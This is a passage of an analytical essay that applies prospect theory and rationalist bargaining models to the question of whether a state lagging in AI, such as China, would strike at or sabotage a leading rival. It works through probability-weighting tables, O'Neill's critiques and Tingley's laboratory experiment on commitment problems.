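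Coding the reference point in advance keeps an analyst from choosing one to fit the decision, but the theory doesn't predict which one leaders will adopt. Tversky and Kahneman admit that there is no formal theory of how people frame their choices, and Levy calls the subject poorly understood. In China's case this uncertainty matters less than it might, because until its leaders accept a permanent AI lag, it is a loss whether they measure from their present position or from parity with the United States.

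### A certain lag against a risky strike

Suppose the lagging state's leaders are certain that a permanent AI lag will lose them d if they wait. A strike would either restore their present position or fail, with probability f, and leave them with a total loss of L. The theory's prediction follows in four steps:

1. Waiting has the value −2.25 × d^0.88.
2. Striking has the value −2.25 × w(f) × L^0.88, because success means no loss at all.
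3. The leaders strike if w(f) × L^0.88 is less than d^0.88. The 2.25 has dropped out.
4. Rearranging, they strike if L is less than d × (1/w(f))^(1/0.88).

On the risk-neutral benchmark, they would strike if L were less than d/f. The table compares the two limits.

| Chance that the strike fails (f) | Weight of that chance, w(f) | Risk-neutral leaders strike if L is below | Prospect theory's leaders strike if L is below |
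|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 20d | 12.1d |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 10d | 7.5d |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 4d | 4.0d |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 2d | 2.45d |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.33d | 1.70d |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 1.11d | 1.34d |

Leaders who behave as prospect theory predicts are as willing to strike as risk-neutral leaders when the chance of failure is a little under one in four. They are more willing when the chance is higher and less willing when it is lower. Tversky and Kahneman's curves also show people gambling to avoid a loss. On those curves, losing $100 for certain is as bad as a 64 per cent chance of losing $200, whereas a risk-neutral person would accept at most a 50 per cent chance.

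At even odds, diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting contribute equally, since either alone would raise the limit from 2d to about 2.2d. At f = 0.9, weighting accounts for most of the increase. Alone, it would raise the limit to 1.29d, compared with 1.13d for diminishing sensitivity. This supports Kahneman and Renshon's view that weighting matters more.

Leaders who behave as prospect theory describes are only modestly more willing to strike than risk-neutral leaders. When the chance of failure is between 50 and 90 per cent, the largest failure loss they would accept is 20 to 28 per cent higher. In the opening section's example, the state would lose 40 by waiting and 100 if an even gamble failed, so L is 2.5 times d. At that ratio, leaders with exactly the median values would narrowly decide to wait, while leaders slightly more willing to gamble would strike.

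But the effect looks much larger in terms of the penalty for a failed strike alone. Failure leaves the lag in place and adds retaliation, sanctions or disgrace, so L is d plus that penalty. When a strike has a 90 per cent chance of failing, risk-neutral leaders accept a penalty of up to 0.11d, while leaders who behave as prospect theory predicts accept about three times as much, up to 0.34d. At even odds the limits are d and 1.45d.

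Prospect theory therefore differs most from the benchmark, proportionally, on gambles that are unlikely to succeed but would add only moderately to the loss if they failed. Sabotage fits that description better than war. A cyberattack on the leading state's laboratories might have little chance of stopping the lag, but leaders who already expected to lose a great deal might not mind the sanctions that followed. An ordinary comparison of losses would underestimate their willingness to attack.

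### When failure might mean nuclear war

In the top rows of the table, prospect theory predicts more caution than risk neutrality does. This is less familiar, because people usually invoke the theory to explain recklessness. If a strike has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of ruin, risk-neutral leaders go ahead unless ruin is at least ten times as bad as the lag. Leaders who behave as prospect theory predicts hold back once ruin is about 7.5 times as bad, because they give the 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.17. They do so for much the same reason that people buy insurance.

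A real strike could fail in more than one way. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of success, a 45 per cent chance of ordinary failure with a loss of 1.2d, and a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. Nuclear war is the worst outcome, so its weight is w(0.05), or 0.11. The weight of ordinary failure is w(0.5) minus w(0.05), or about 0.34. The leaders therefore give nuclear war more than double the weight of its actual probability, and ordinary failure a quarter less. They refuse to strike if nuclear war would be more than 6.7 times as bad as the lag, while risk-neutral leaders refuse only if it would be more than 9.2 times as bad.

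When the odds of success are even, leaders who behave as prospect theory predicts would normally take more risk than rationalist leaders. A 5 per cent chance of nuclear war is enough to make them more cautious instead, provided they think nuclear war would be many times worse than lagging in AI. If they believed the lag would itself destroy their state, they could not see nuclear war as many times worse, and the extra caution would not affect their choice.

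The prediction is least reliable for very small risks. Tversky and Kahneman's formula fits their data well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent. Below 5 per cent, they say, people may either greatly exaggerate a risk or ignore it completely. Levy adds that the usual attitudes to risk may break down when losses are catastrophic. Both problems apply to a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, so an analyst can't use the theory to predict whether Chinese leaders would exaggerate that risk or ignore it.

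Evidence about how the leaders discuss a strike would be more useful than the formula. They are likely to be extra cautious if their advisers keep raising the danger of nuclear escalation. If the leaders plan as though escalation won't happen, they are in effect choosing between success and ordinary failure, and are bolder than the benchmark.

### Whether waiting is ever a sure loss

The base case gives leaders a choice between a certain loss and a gamble, as many of the experiments do. According to Wikisum's *Levy*, a set of students' notes on the 1997 article, foreign policy rarely offers such a choice, because even keeping the status quo involves risk. The objection is serious for AI because nobody knows whether a lag will be permanent. If leaders think a permanent lag is only probable, waiting is also a gamble, and a strike loses much of the appeal it had as an alternative to a certain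 loss.

Research on choices made in stages offers a partial reply. In an experiment that Kahneman and Renshon report, people imagined a game with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage. They had to choose in advance between a certain $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $45 if they reached it. Nearly three-quarters chose the certain $30. But when others faced the same odds in a single step, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, 58 per cent chose the chance of $45. The first group seem to have forgotten that they would probably never reach the second stage. Kahneman and Tversky called this the pseudo-certainty effect.

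Kahneman and Renshon find the same mistake in Israel's debate in the 1970s about returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. Holding the Sinai would have helped Israel if war broke out. Israeli hawks emphasised that advantage and, in Kahneman and Renshon's view, neglected the possibility that returning the territory would make war less likely.

Chinese leaders could reason about AI in the same way. IAPS examined the premise that China would be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Leaders who concentrated on the consequences of American success might come to treat the loss as certain, even if they doubted that the United States would succeed. The base case would then describe their choice better than their own probability estimates would. Analysts can look for this in the leaders' speeches and planning documents, where warnings about what will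 happen "once" the Americans succeed are better evidence of it than discussions of whether they will.

Even a successful strike would probably leave the state worse off than it is now. Suppose the state would still lose a fifth of d, perhaps through broken trade. At even odds, the risk-neutral limit falls from 2d to 1.8d and prospect theory's limit falls from 2.45d to 2.09d. The gap narrows because of diminishing sensitivity, which makes losing a fifth of d feel nearly a quarter as bad as losing all of it. The same adjustment applies if Chinese leaders measure losses from parity and a successful strike would only stop them from falling further behind.

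### What the losses are measured in

O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, raises a more basic difficulty with Levy's claim that leaders take "excessive" risks after a loss. Economists call people risk-neutral if they are indifferent between $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. That definition works because money comes in equal units, which national standing lacks. Nobody can say whether the step from victory to stalemate is as large as the step from stalemate to defeat, so it may be meaningless to say that a leader took more risk than the average outcome justified.

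Even when units exist, the choice of unit can reverse the result. In O'Neill's example, an investor faces an uncertain interest rate for ten years. The same preferences count as risk-seeking if the analyst measures outcomes in percentage points of interest, but risk-averse if the analyst uses dollars. Analysts of a strike on an AI programme might likewise reach different conclusions depending on whether they count deaths, national income or years of Communist Party rule.

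I think O'Neill is right about the exact limits. Saying that leaders would strike if failure were less than 2.45 times as bad as the lag is meaningless unless the analyst explains what quantity is being compared. The figures in the table are worked examples, not measurements of a real government.

The objection applies only partly to probability weighting, because weighting concerns how leaders treat the odds. Suppose a leader feels, for whatever reason, that a failed strike would be seven times as bad as the lag. If the chance of failure is 10 per cent, taking the odds at face value favours a strike, because the expected harm is 0.7 times that of the lag. If the leader instead gives that chance a weight of 0.17, the weighted harm is about 1.2 times that of the lag, which favours waiting.

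One of O'Neill's solutions is to compare people with each other, or with themselves at another time, which requires no neutral standard. Britain and France intervened in the Suez crisis and the United States stayed out. That may show that Britain and France were more willing to take risks than the United States, but it can't show that they were risk-seeking in absolute terms. Prospect theory can make such comparative predictions about AI. The same Chinese leaders should be more willing to attempt a long-shot strike while they regard the lag as a loss than after they accept it. An analyst could also compare two factions that agree on the odds but measure gains and losses from different reference points.

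O'Neill's other solution keeps a neutral standard but doesn't need equal units. Suppose someone would like both a car and a boat. One gamble gives an even chance of getting both or neither, while another gives exactly one, with even odds on which. Both gambles offer the same chance of getting each item, so a risk-neutral person is indifferent between them. A risk-seeker prefers the first, and a cautious person prefers the second. O'Neill shows that this definition, together with a theory of choice by R. D. Luce, still yields the usual claim that people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, although the exact limits do require equal units.

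A risky choice doesn't prove that a leader likes risk, because a cautious leader will also choose an uncertain option if it looks good enough. O'Neill also suspects that scholars pick their cases with hindsight. They cite the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba as a sign of risk-taking, but not Kennedy's later blockade of the island, which succeeded. A fair test would include gambles that succeeded and cases where losing leaders chose not to gamble.

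### Whether a state can be loss-averse

The experiments tested individuals, but a government would decide whether to strike. Powell, whose model gave the condition for war discussed earlier, has criticised behavioural theories for this mismatch. *Better than a bet* (Davis 2022) quotes the political scientist Janice Stein's reply that states can't calculate either, "only their leaders can". The objection therefore applies equally to theories that assume rational states.

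Davis thinks we should ask when circumstances force a government to behave rationally, whatever its leaders are like. He expects this when competition is fierce and survival is uncertain, when leaders can easily get information and agree about cause and effect, and when domestic institutions correct individual mistakes. His example is Europe between about 1450 and 1550, when improved cannon made castles much easier to breach. States that failed to adapt disappeared, so those that remained behaved as if they had calculated well.

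An AI lag meets only some of these conditions. If it threatened survival, leaders would have strong reason to think carefully. But information about a rival's AI is poor, and experts disagree about what a lead would achieve. Cannon eliminated many states over a century, whereas there are only a few great powers and none has yet experienced a permanent AI lag, so competition hasn't yet eliminated governments that misjudge one. I think Davis's conditions leave more room for psychology here than in a conventional arms race, where leaders can learn from earlier races.

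Institutions at home might still restrain a leader who wanted to gamble. Levy considers it unproven that loss aversion carries over from individuals to groups, and he returned to the conceptual and methodological problems of applying the theory to politics in *Applications of prospect theory to political science* (2003). But Kahneman and Renshon cite research suggesting that groups are more likely than individuals to keep putting resources into a failing project, especially when the person who started it is still in charge. They add that leaders often have little to gain personally from giving up, even when their followers would be better off.

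An analyst should therefore find out who would make the decision. The base case is most relevant if the decision would rest with a few people who had staked their reputations on catching up. It is less relevant if the armed forces, economic ministries and party elders could each block a strike and did not all see the lag as a loss.

### When the other side responds

Levy also pointed out that prospect theory describes a single person's choice, while a lagging state faces a rival that can respond. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* addresses this by putting the theory's value and weighting functions into Fearon's bargaining model and comparing four types of reference point. The choice of reference point matters more in bargaining than in a gamble with money because each government can have a different idea of what is rightfully its own.

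A formal analysis from 2006 examined a deterrence game in which the challenger's status quo was getting worse and the challenger didn't know whether the defender would resist. It found that common claims about how challengers behave when they see the status quo as good or bad held only under added conditions, and were false in some circumstances. The result also depended on how the status quo compared with the other main outcomes. This comparison matters in the base case too, where leaders who face a certain loss of d still don't strike at even odds if failure would lose them 3d. So an analyst can't predict a strike just by establishing that Chinese leaders think they are losing.

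Levy's hypotheses about interaction suggest that threats will work less well against such leaders. He expects it to be easier to deter a rival from making a gain than from recovering a loss. An American threat to retaliate for sabotage might stop a government that wanted to get ahead but fail to stop one trying to get back something it had lost.

Loss aversion itself matters again once the two governments negotiate, because a deal involves both gains and losses. In Kahneman and Renshon's example of mutual disarmament, two countries each cut their arsenals by 10 per cent, but each feels its own cut more than its rival's, so the equal exchange looks unfair to both. With the median values, a government would make a concession only if what it got in return was worth about two and a half times as much to it. Commitment-problem models leave out this obstacle, which could lead two governments to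 reject terms that would leave both better off, even if they trusted each other's promises completely.

The two governments could also start from incompatible reference points. Suppose American leaders regard 70 per cent of the influence in East Asia as theirs by right, and Chinese leaders regard 50 per cent as theirs. The two shares add to 120 per cent, so any division leaves at least one government feeling that it has lost.

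Levy expects cooperation to be easier when states are dividing gains or agreeing not to take something than when they must give up what they have. If so, limits on AI systems that neither country has built would be easier to negotiate than the closure of existing data centres. For the same reason, a government that wanted such limits should seek them before the leading state comes to regard its advantage as its own, which can happen almost immediately after a gain.

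## Where the predictions differ

An analyst can find where the theories disagree by changing one condition at a time and seeing when a strike becomes worthwhile. Suppose a strike fails with probability f, leaving a total loss of L, and otherwise restores the lagging state's present position. On the risk-neutral benchmark, leaders strike when q times d exceeds f times L. Below, "loss-averse leaders" means leaders who follow the formulas that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their median student, even in comparisons where loss aversion cancels out.

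### From a likely lag to a certain one

In the table, a strike has an even chance of failing. The second and third columns show the largest L that each kind of leader would accept if L were the same however likely the lag is. This is artificial, because the lag may or may not still arrive after a failed strike. The last two columns therefore show the largest added loss, such as retaliation, that leaders would accept if failure left the lag as likely as before.

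| Certainty of the lag (q) | Benchmark: largest L | Loss-averse: largest L | Benchmark: largest added loss | Loss-averse: largest added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20d | 0.33d | 0.10d | 0.11d |
| 50% | 1.00d | 1.00d | 0.50d | 0.37d |
| 90% | 1.80d | 1.84d | 0.90d | 0.91d |
| 100% | 2.00d | 2.45d | 1.00d | 1.45d |

When the lag is 90 per cent likely, the two kinds of leader are almost indistinguishable. When it becomes certain, the benchmark limits rise by a ninth, but the loss-averse limit on L rises by a third and the loss-averse limit on the added loss by 60 per cent. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) called the extra weight people give to certain outcomes the certainty effect.

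Loss-averse leaders also look bolder when the lag is unlikely. At a 10 per cent chance of the lag, they accept an L about two-thirds higher than the benchmark, but this result depends on the artificial assumption. If a failed strike instead leaves the lag as likely as before, the difference almost disappears. At a 50 per cent chance, loss-averse leaders are then more cautious than the benchmark, because they overweight the 25 per cent chance of the worst outcome, a failed strike followed by the lag. The contrast between the predictions is therefore much more reliable when the lag is nearly certain than when it is unlikely.

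The certainty effect also appears among professionals and when nobody states the odds. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers a choice between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The certain sum was chosen by 68 per cent of the managers. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. This reduced both options equally but left neither certain, and 77 per cent now chose the bet. Because the managers were choosing between gains, the experiment supports the certainty effect but not the claim that people gamble to avoid losses.

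Copeland also expects more danger when leaders think decline is inevitable, so an attack at that point would not by itself support loss aversion over his theory. But his reason is that milder policies can't prevent such a decline. If leaders were sure they would fall behind by doing nothing but thought racing could still prevent this, dynamic differentials theory would predict a race. To isolate the certainty effect, an analyst therefore needs a case where leaders became surer that they would fall behind by doing nothing, but no more pessimistic about racing.

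In commitment-problem models, greater certainty can make war more likely or less likely. Once the lagging state is deciding whether to fight, a rise in q from 90 to 100 per cent increases its motive by a ninth, as in the benchmark. But Debs and Monteiro argue, according to a summary in Political Violence at a Glance, that the leading state should show restraint when a military programme would be clearly visible, because the threat of attack deters it. In the loss-aversion accounts, the important moment is instead when the lagging state's leaders give up hope.

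### From a shallow lag to a deep one

If the lag is certain and L is fixed, a deeper lag leaves leaders with less to lose by gambling, so they will accept a higher chance of failure.

| Depth of the lag | Benchmark: highest f | Loss-averse: highest f |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of L | 10% | 7% |
| A quarter of L | 25% | 25% |
| Half of L | 50% | 64% |
| Nine-tenths of L | 90% | 98% |

Loss-averse leaders are more cautious than the benchmark when the lag would lose them less than about a quarter of what a failed strike would, and bolder when it would lose them more. The 98 per cent figure is the least reliable because it lies beyond the range where the formula fits the data well. But the students' answers show the same pattern without the formula. The median student thought a certain loss of $8 was as bad as a 5 per cent chance of losing $100, and a certain loss of $84 was as bad as a 95 per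 cent chance of losing $100.

The loss-aversion accounts predict that the same leaders should turn down a favourable gamble over a minor lag but take a desperate one over a ruinous lag. Neither rationalist theory predicts this switch. In commitment-problem models, the motive for war grows in proportion to the lag, and in Copeland's theory, a deeper lag makes accepting inferiority less safe.

That prediction is of little use because analysts can't estimate f precisely. At a depth of a tenth of L, the theories disagree only when f is between 7 and 10 per cent. At half of L, they disagree when f is between 50 and 64 per cent. Even with this wider range, a historian would struggle to show that a leader thought failure was 60 per cent likely rather than 45.

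### From the old position to the accepted lag

In both comparisons so far, leaders measured their losses from the present position. The next comparison changes only the position they measure from. The lag is still certain, the chance of failure is still even, and the benchmark limit on L stays at 2.00d.

If leaders measure gains and losses from their present position, the loss-averse limit is 2.45d. If they measure from an aspiration one d higher, such as a lead they have promised to achieve, even a successful strike leaves them d short, and the limit falls slightly, to 2.29d. It wouldn't fall below about 2.20d however high the aspiration. It may not fall at all, because Kahneman and Tversky found that people generally disregard whatever all their options have in common. If leaders disregarded the shortfall common to every outcome, the limit would still be 2.45d. An analyst who can't tell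 whether China's leaders measure from today's position or from parity with the United States can therefore leave the question open with little effect on the estimated limit.

Accepting the lag makes much more difference. Once the leaders have accepted it, waiting feels like no change, a successful strike feels like a gain of d, and failure feels like a loss of L − d. The limit on L falls to 1.36d. The lag accounts for d of that and remains if the strike fails. The leaders will therefore risk an added loss of only 0.36d, about a quarter of the 1.45d they would have risked before accepting the lag.

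This is the only one of the three comparisons whose answer depends on the strength of loss aversion, λ. If λ were much weaker, for example 1.31 instead of 2.25, the limit after acceptance would be 1.67d. With no loss aversion (λ = 1), it would be 1.92d. So most analysts' uncertainty about λ affects how much acceptance restrains leaders, but not whether it does.

The table lists each theory's predictions for a change in each of these conditions and for some events that outsiders might be able to observe.

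| What changes | Risk-neutral benchmark | Dynamic differentials theory | Commitment-problem models | Loss-aversion accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lag goes from 90 per cent likely to certain | Slightly more willing to strike | Harder policy, but war only if milder measures would do little | Motive rises by a ninth; war if that crosses the threshold | Much more willing to strike |
| A certain lag becomes deeper | More willing, in proportion | Moves from acceptance towards crisis and war | Motive rises in proportion | Moves from more cautious than the benchmark to bolder |
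| Leaders accept the lag, but nothing else changes | No change | No change | No change | Much less willing to strike |
| The lag has arrived and stopped growing | Strikes only if that would reduce its average loss | No new motive unless leaders fear attack or further decline | No war | Danger lasts until leaders accept the lag |
| The leading state gives a weak but believable guarantee | Helps a little | Helps if it protects survival | Helps if the motive is near the threshold | Helps a great deal if the lag had seemed certain |
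| The leading state offers compensation | Works as well as a guarantee of equal value | Works only if it improves the chance of survival | Works if paid now; a promise to pay later fails unless something enforces it | Has to be worth more than a guarantee |
| Only the description of the lag changes | No change | No change | No change | Policy may change |

### After the lag has become a fact

Suppose China has fallen behind, the American lead has stopped growing, and both governments know it. In commitment-problem models, China no longer has a reason to fight. Copeland's theory predicts the same, except that China might still fight if it expected an attack.

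The loss-aversion accounts predict a longer period of danger. Leaders who still think of the old position as theirs face a certain loss, and gambling appeals to them most when they face one. According to Levy, people who have suffered a series of losses tend to judge their position by the running total and take risks to wipe it out. Five years of disappointing news about AI might feel like one large loss that the leaders could still recover. The danger should last until they accept the lag, however long that takes.

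An attack that came years after the lead had stabilised, from a government whose speeches and budgets still treated the old position as its due, would count against the commitment-problem explanation. But three other explanations would have to fail first:

- The leaders may have expected the gap to start growing again.
- They may have acquired a new means of attack that improved their chances.
- They may have only just discovered how far behind they were.

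Peace after a state has fallen behind is weaker evidence. Its leaders may have accepted their position, as the loss-aversion accounts allow, or striking a stronger rival may have been too dangerous.

Unlike the commitment-problem models, the benchmark includes no bargaining. It compares a strike only with doing nothing, so it predicts that a risk-neutral state would attack after falling behind whenever that reduced its average loss. In the commitment-problem models, the leading state would anticipate the attack and offer just enough to make it pointless. The benchmark therefore does not represent every rationalist theory.

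### Guarantees and compensation

A guarantee makes the feared loss smaller or less likely, while compensation gives the lagging state something else of value without changing the loss. Under the risk-neutral benchmark, the state is indifferent between the two if they are worth the same and certain to be delivered.

Suppose a strike has an even chance of failing, and the lagging state's leaders think the lag is certain. The leading state then gives a weak guarantee, which leads them to see a one-in-ten chance of escaping the loss. The benchmark limit on L falls from 2.00d to 1.80d, while the loss-averse limit falls three times as far, from 2.45d to 1.84d. If the leaders had first thought the lag was 60 per cent likely and the guarantee had reduced this to 50 per cent, the loss-averse limit would have fallen only from 1.16d to 1.00d. Loss-averse leaders who think the loss is certain should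 therefore respond strongly to a little doubt, and less to further reassurance.

This would strengthen Patell and Guest's case for American restraint, since they don't expect any single measure to reassure China completely. They also describe a much stronger measure, the foreclosure guarantee, which would make it impossible for the United States to use AI to threaten a rival's survival. Foreclosure would also appeal to loss-averse leaders if they believed in it, because they would overvalue removing a small risk completely. Commitment-problem models give no extra weight to changes at either end of the risk scale, and in them a weak guarantee matters only near the threshold for war.

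Compensation should work less well on loss-averse leaders. Suppose a state would lose 40 units if it were sure to lag and 76 if it struck and failed, again with an even chance of failure (the numbers are invented). Risk-neutral leaders would slightly prefer to strike, and a guarantee or compensation worth 2 units would be enough to stop them. To stop loss-averse leaders, a guarantee would have to cut the loss from lagging by 9. Compensation would also have to be worth 9 if they subtracted it from that loss, but 16 if they counted it separately.

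Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats should emphasise work that would benefit everyone, such as using AI to eradicate disease, because this might offset rivals' fears of coercion. According to the loss-aversion accounts, the benefits would have to be considerably larger than the fears to offset them. According to Copeland's theory, a cure for cancer wouldn't make China's leaders feel safer unless it strengthened the state.

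Commitment-problem models focus instead on when the leading state would deliver what it offers. Powell argues that a promise to deliver later is worth little if the leading state will by then be strong enough to break it. So an analyst can learn nothing about loss aversion from a refusal of promised trade, aid or chips, because a calculating state would refuse too.

A fairer test would be a transfer that the lagging state received up front and the leading state couldn't take back. If the lagging state's leaders turned down such a deal but accepted a guarantee of similar value, they would be behaving as the loss-aversion accounts predict. Even then, the analyst would have to judge what the transfer was worth to the leaders, who might also have been holding out for more. A transfer of advanced chips would also reduce the lag itself, which makes it closer to a guarantee than to compensation.

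The theories also disagree about gradual demands. Fearon showed in 1996 that when the disputed good is itself a source of power, such as strategic territory, a calculating state should keep conceding, even if this ends in its elimination, as long as each demand is small and shifts the balance of power only gradually. Movsisyan (2021), in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, finds this implausible because real governments rarely give up even minor territory without a fight. In Movsisyan's model, a state that expects to lose becomes more willing to take risks and cares more about the future. Simulations with these two changes gave substantially different results from the standard model.

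If the United States demanded that China accept one more restriction on its AI companies every few months, the standard model would predict a series of concessions, while Movsisyan's model suggests that China would resist sooner. But a state might also resist a small demand because it suspected that giving way would invite larger ones. Because Movsisyan presents the model as an extension of rational choice, early resistance would be evidence that fear of loss changes how states bargain, not that their leaders are irrational.

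### When only the description changes

The sharpest test is to change how the options are described without changing the options themselves. Levy points out that if people always measured gains and losses from the status quo, a conventional rational-choice theory could explain most of these findings with a utility curve that is steeper for losses and bends the other way below the status quo. It is much harder for such a theory to explain why people choose differently when only the description changes. For example, whether doctors describe a treatment as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent mortality rate affects which treatment people prefer. Nearly all rational-choice theories assume that this shouldn't happen, although some theorists have built weaker versions that permit it.

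For the lagging state, the description that sets the reference point matters most. Advisers could tell their leaders that the country has lost its place at the frontier of AI, or that it holds a secure second place. Suppose a strike has an even chance of failing and L is 2.2 times d. Loss-averse leaders would strike if they accepted the first description but wait if they accepted the second. Under the benchmark, they would wait in both cases. If L were 1.7 times d, the benchmark would favour a strike in both cases, but loss-averse leaders who accepted the second description would still wait.

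The test is hard to apply to real decisions because governments seldom change how they describe the gap without learning something new. If an adviser switches from reporting a gap of 5 per cent to reporting a delay of seven months, leaders may reasonably conclude that the adviser has become more worried. The decision can also change the description, since leaders who have already decided not to fight have a strong reason to start calling the lag acceptable.

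The two predictions are easiest to test when the wording changes before the policy does, and for an unrelated reason. The autumn 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis index comes fairly close, because its new tests could widen the reported gap between the same models. A sudden change in Chinese policy after such a revision would suggest loss aversion but not prove it, because the new tests might have revealed a real weakness.

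### Attacks that would prove nothing

Suppose a lag is certain and a strike has a 25 per cent chance of failing, with an L of 1.5d. Risk-neutral leaders would strike at any L up to 4d, as would loss-averse leaders who measured from their old position. Loss-averse leaders who had already accepted the lag would strike at any L up to 1.84d. If the lag would also weaken the state enough to cross the threshold for war in commitment-problem models, and threaten its survival more than the strike would, every theory predicts an attack. An analyst who saw an attack could therefore infer that the leaders thought it was worth it, but not how they reached that view.

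Low-risk, deniable sabotage is the most likely example of behavior that fits all the theories, because each allows a state to sabotage a rival when it can gain something and lose very little. If China hacked an American laboratory to slow its work, supporters of each theory could claim the attack as evidence. Sabotage distinguishes loss-averse leaders from the rationalist benchmark only when it is unlikely to succeed and carries a moderate penalty.

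Peace can also fail to show which theory is right. If a strike would probably lead to nuclear war, all the theories predict that the lagging state will hold back, unless its leaders think the lag would be nearly as bad. They also all predict restraint if the leaders doubt that the lag will last and expect to lose little from it. Restraint favours the loss-aversion accounts only in unusual cases, such as when leaders decline a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success because failure would be eight or nine times as bad as the lag.

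Even an attack inside the range where the theories disagree may do little to show which one is right. If the lag is certain and an attack has an even chance of failure, attacking when L is 2.3d fits loss-averse leaders but not risk-neutral ones. But risk-neutral leaders who thought the chance of failure was 41 per cent would accept an L of up to 2.45d, the same as loss-averse leaders who thought it was 50 per cent. Nobody can reconstruct a leader's estimate accurately enough to distinguish mild optimism about a strike from loss aversion.

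Leaders' feelings about unknown odds can cause the same confusion. Tversky and Kahneman note that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions, and often prefer to bet on subjects they understand. A government that had studied war for decades and AI for only a few years might prefer the risks of a strike because it felt it understood them. O'Neill warns that a person's attitude toward unknown odds is different from a taste for risk, and cites several experiments that found no correlation between the two.

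Comparing one government's decisions over time avoids some of these problems. If the same leaders rejected a strike one year and attempted a similar one later, without thinking success any more likely, an analyst could ask how their view of the lag had changed. O'Neill mentions research that compared President Roosevelt's views in this way, before and after he changed his mind about intervening in the Munich crisis.

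### When the risk is the only evidence of the reference point

The most serious mistake is to infer the reference point from the gamble it is meant to explain. If the lag is certain and an attack has an even chance of failure, the loss-averse limit on L is 2.45d before the leaders accept the lag and 1.36d afterward. Suppose L was about 2d. If the leaders attacked, an analyst could say that they had never accepted the lag. If they waited, the analyst could say that they had, so the theory would fit either decision without explaining it.

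Levy illustrates the problem with Saddam Hussein's refusal to leave Kuwait in 1990–91, despite threats from the United States and the United Nations. Perhaps Saddam had quickly come to see Kuwait as his, so withdrawal felt like a loss and he gambled to avoid it. Or perhaps he still measured from the position before the invasion, but found it so intolerable that he preferred to risk war than return to it. Both accounts explain why he stayed, but they imply different bargaining strategies for the United States. A face-saving reward for withdrawal would have had to make up for the loss of Kuwait under the first account, and address whatever made the old position intolerable under the second. Only independent evidence of how Saddam saw his choice, such as what he told his advisers before the threats began, could show which account is right.

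## Checking the assumptions in experiments and crisis games

The rationalist theories assume that leaders look ahead and fight only when no deal on offer is better than war. The loss-aversion accounts assume that leaders facing a certain loss will gamble to escape it. Researchers have tested the first assumption on students and the second on students and politicians. Organisers of crisis games have also watched groups of experienced people argue about AI itself, but these games are much less controlled than experiments, so it is harder to tell what caused the players' choices.

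### Fighting before power shifts

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) reported a direct laboratory test of a commitment problem. A computer anonymously paired students to divide a resource worth one point per period. One student made an offer, and the other could accept it or fight. If they fought, each lost 0.2 points, and a lottery gave the winner the whole resource for the rest of the match. The student receiving offers had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first period but only a 30 per cent chance from the second period on. Both students knew this, so the one receiving offers was in the lagging state's position.

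Tingley ran two versions of the game with 36 students in each. After every period, the match had a 70 per cent chance of continuing in the long version and 30 per cent in the short one. Power shifted only if the match reached a second period, so these were also the chances that the decline would happen.

Under the commitment-problem condition for war, the declining student in the long version should fight even if offered the whole resource, because the discounted fall in power (0.28) exceeds the threshold (about 0.11). In the short version, the fall (0.12) is below the threshold (about 0.31), so the student should accept any offer of about 0.73 or more.

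Each student played the 11 others in the session, then played them all again. The table shows how often students rejected the first offer of a match.

| Size of the offer | Long version, first time through | Short version, first time through | Long version, second time through | Short version, second time through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 54% | 55% | 63% | 51% |
| 0.5 or more | 48% | 38% | 61% | 45% |
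| 0.7 or more | 43% | 24% | 61% | 35% |

Across all offers, rejection rates differed little between the two versions, partly because students in the short version offered too little. Their average offer the second time through was 0.63, which the student in the declining role had good reason to refuse. When offers were 0.7 or more, the rejection rate was 26 percentage points higher in the long version, a difference that chance would rarely produce. People will therefore fight to avoid bargaining from weakness later, even in a game that doesn't mention war or countries.

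The students were much less consistent than the model. In the short version they rejected 35 per cent of offers of 0.7 or more, when they should have accepted nearly all of them. Laboratory studies of conflict often find more fighting than theory predicts. But the students' mistakes cost them very little. Refusing an offer of 0.8 reduced a student's expected earnings by about seven cents, and only if the computer picked that half of the session for payment.

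Students also made the opposite mistake, which could cost them far more. In the long version they accepted 39 per cent of offers of 0.7 or more when they should have fought. Accepting 0.8 cost them about 77 cents if the other student later took everything the shift in power allowed. It cost only about 17 cents if they expected an even split in later periods, so some of them may have trusted the other student not to exploit the shift.

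Other students may have disliked gambling. The students began each match with nothing, so they probably saw the resource as something to gain, and prospect theory predicts caution when a gain is likely. Leaders who thought they were losing something they already had might fight more readily than the students did.

Tingley kept the shift in power at 40 percentage points throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a deeper lag leads to more fighting. It is more informative about certainty, because students fought more when the decline was 70 per cent likely than when it was 30 per cent likely. But it doesn't cover the step from 90 per cent to certain, where the rationalist and loss-aversion predictions differ most.

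Fighting also meant a loss of 0.2 points in both versions, but a long match was worth more in total, so the loss was 6 per cent of its average value, compared with 14 per cent for a short match. This smaller relative loss may explain some of the extra fighting in long matches. Both losses are tiny compared with those from a nuclear war, and students who will risk 6 per cent of the stake may not risk most of it.

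When the students played again, the gap between the versions in rejections of good offers grew from 19 to 26 points, which Tingley thinks was probably due to learning. But these rejections also rose in the short version, where the model predicts few. In a follow-up with a game theory class, students who had heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 per cent more likely to reject an offer than those who hadn't. The margin of error ran from 5 per cent less likely to 25 per cent more likely, so the lecture may have had no effect.

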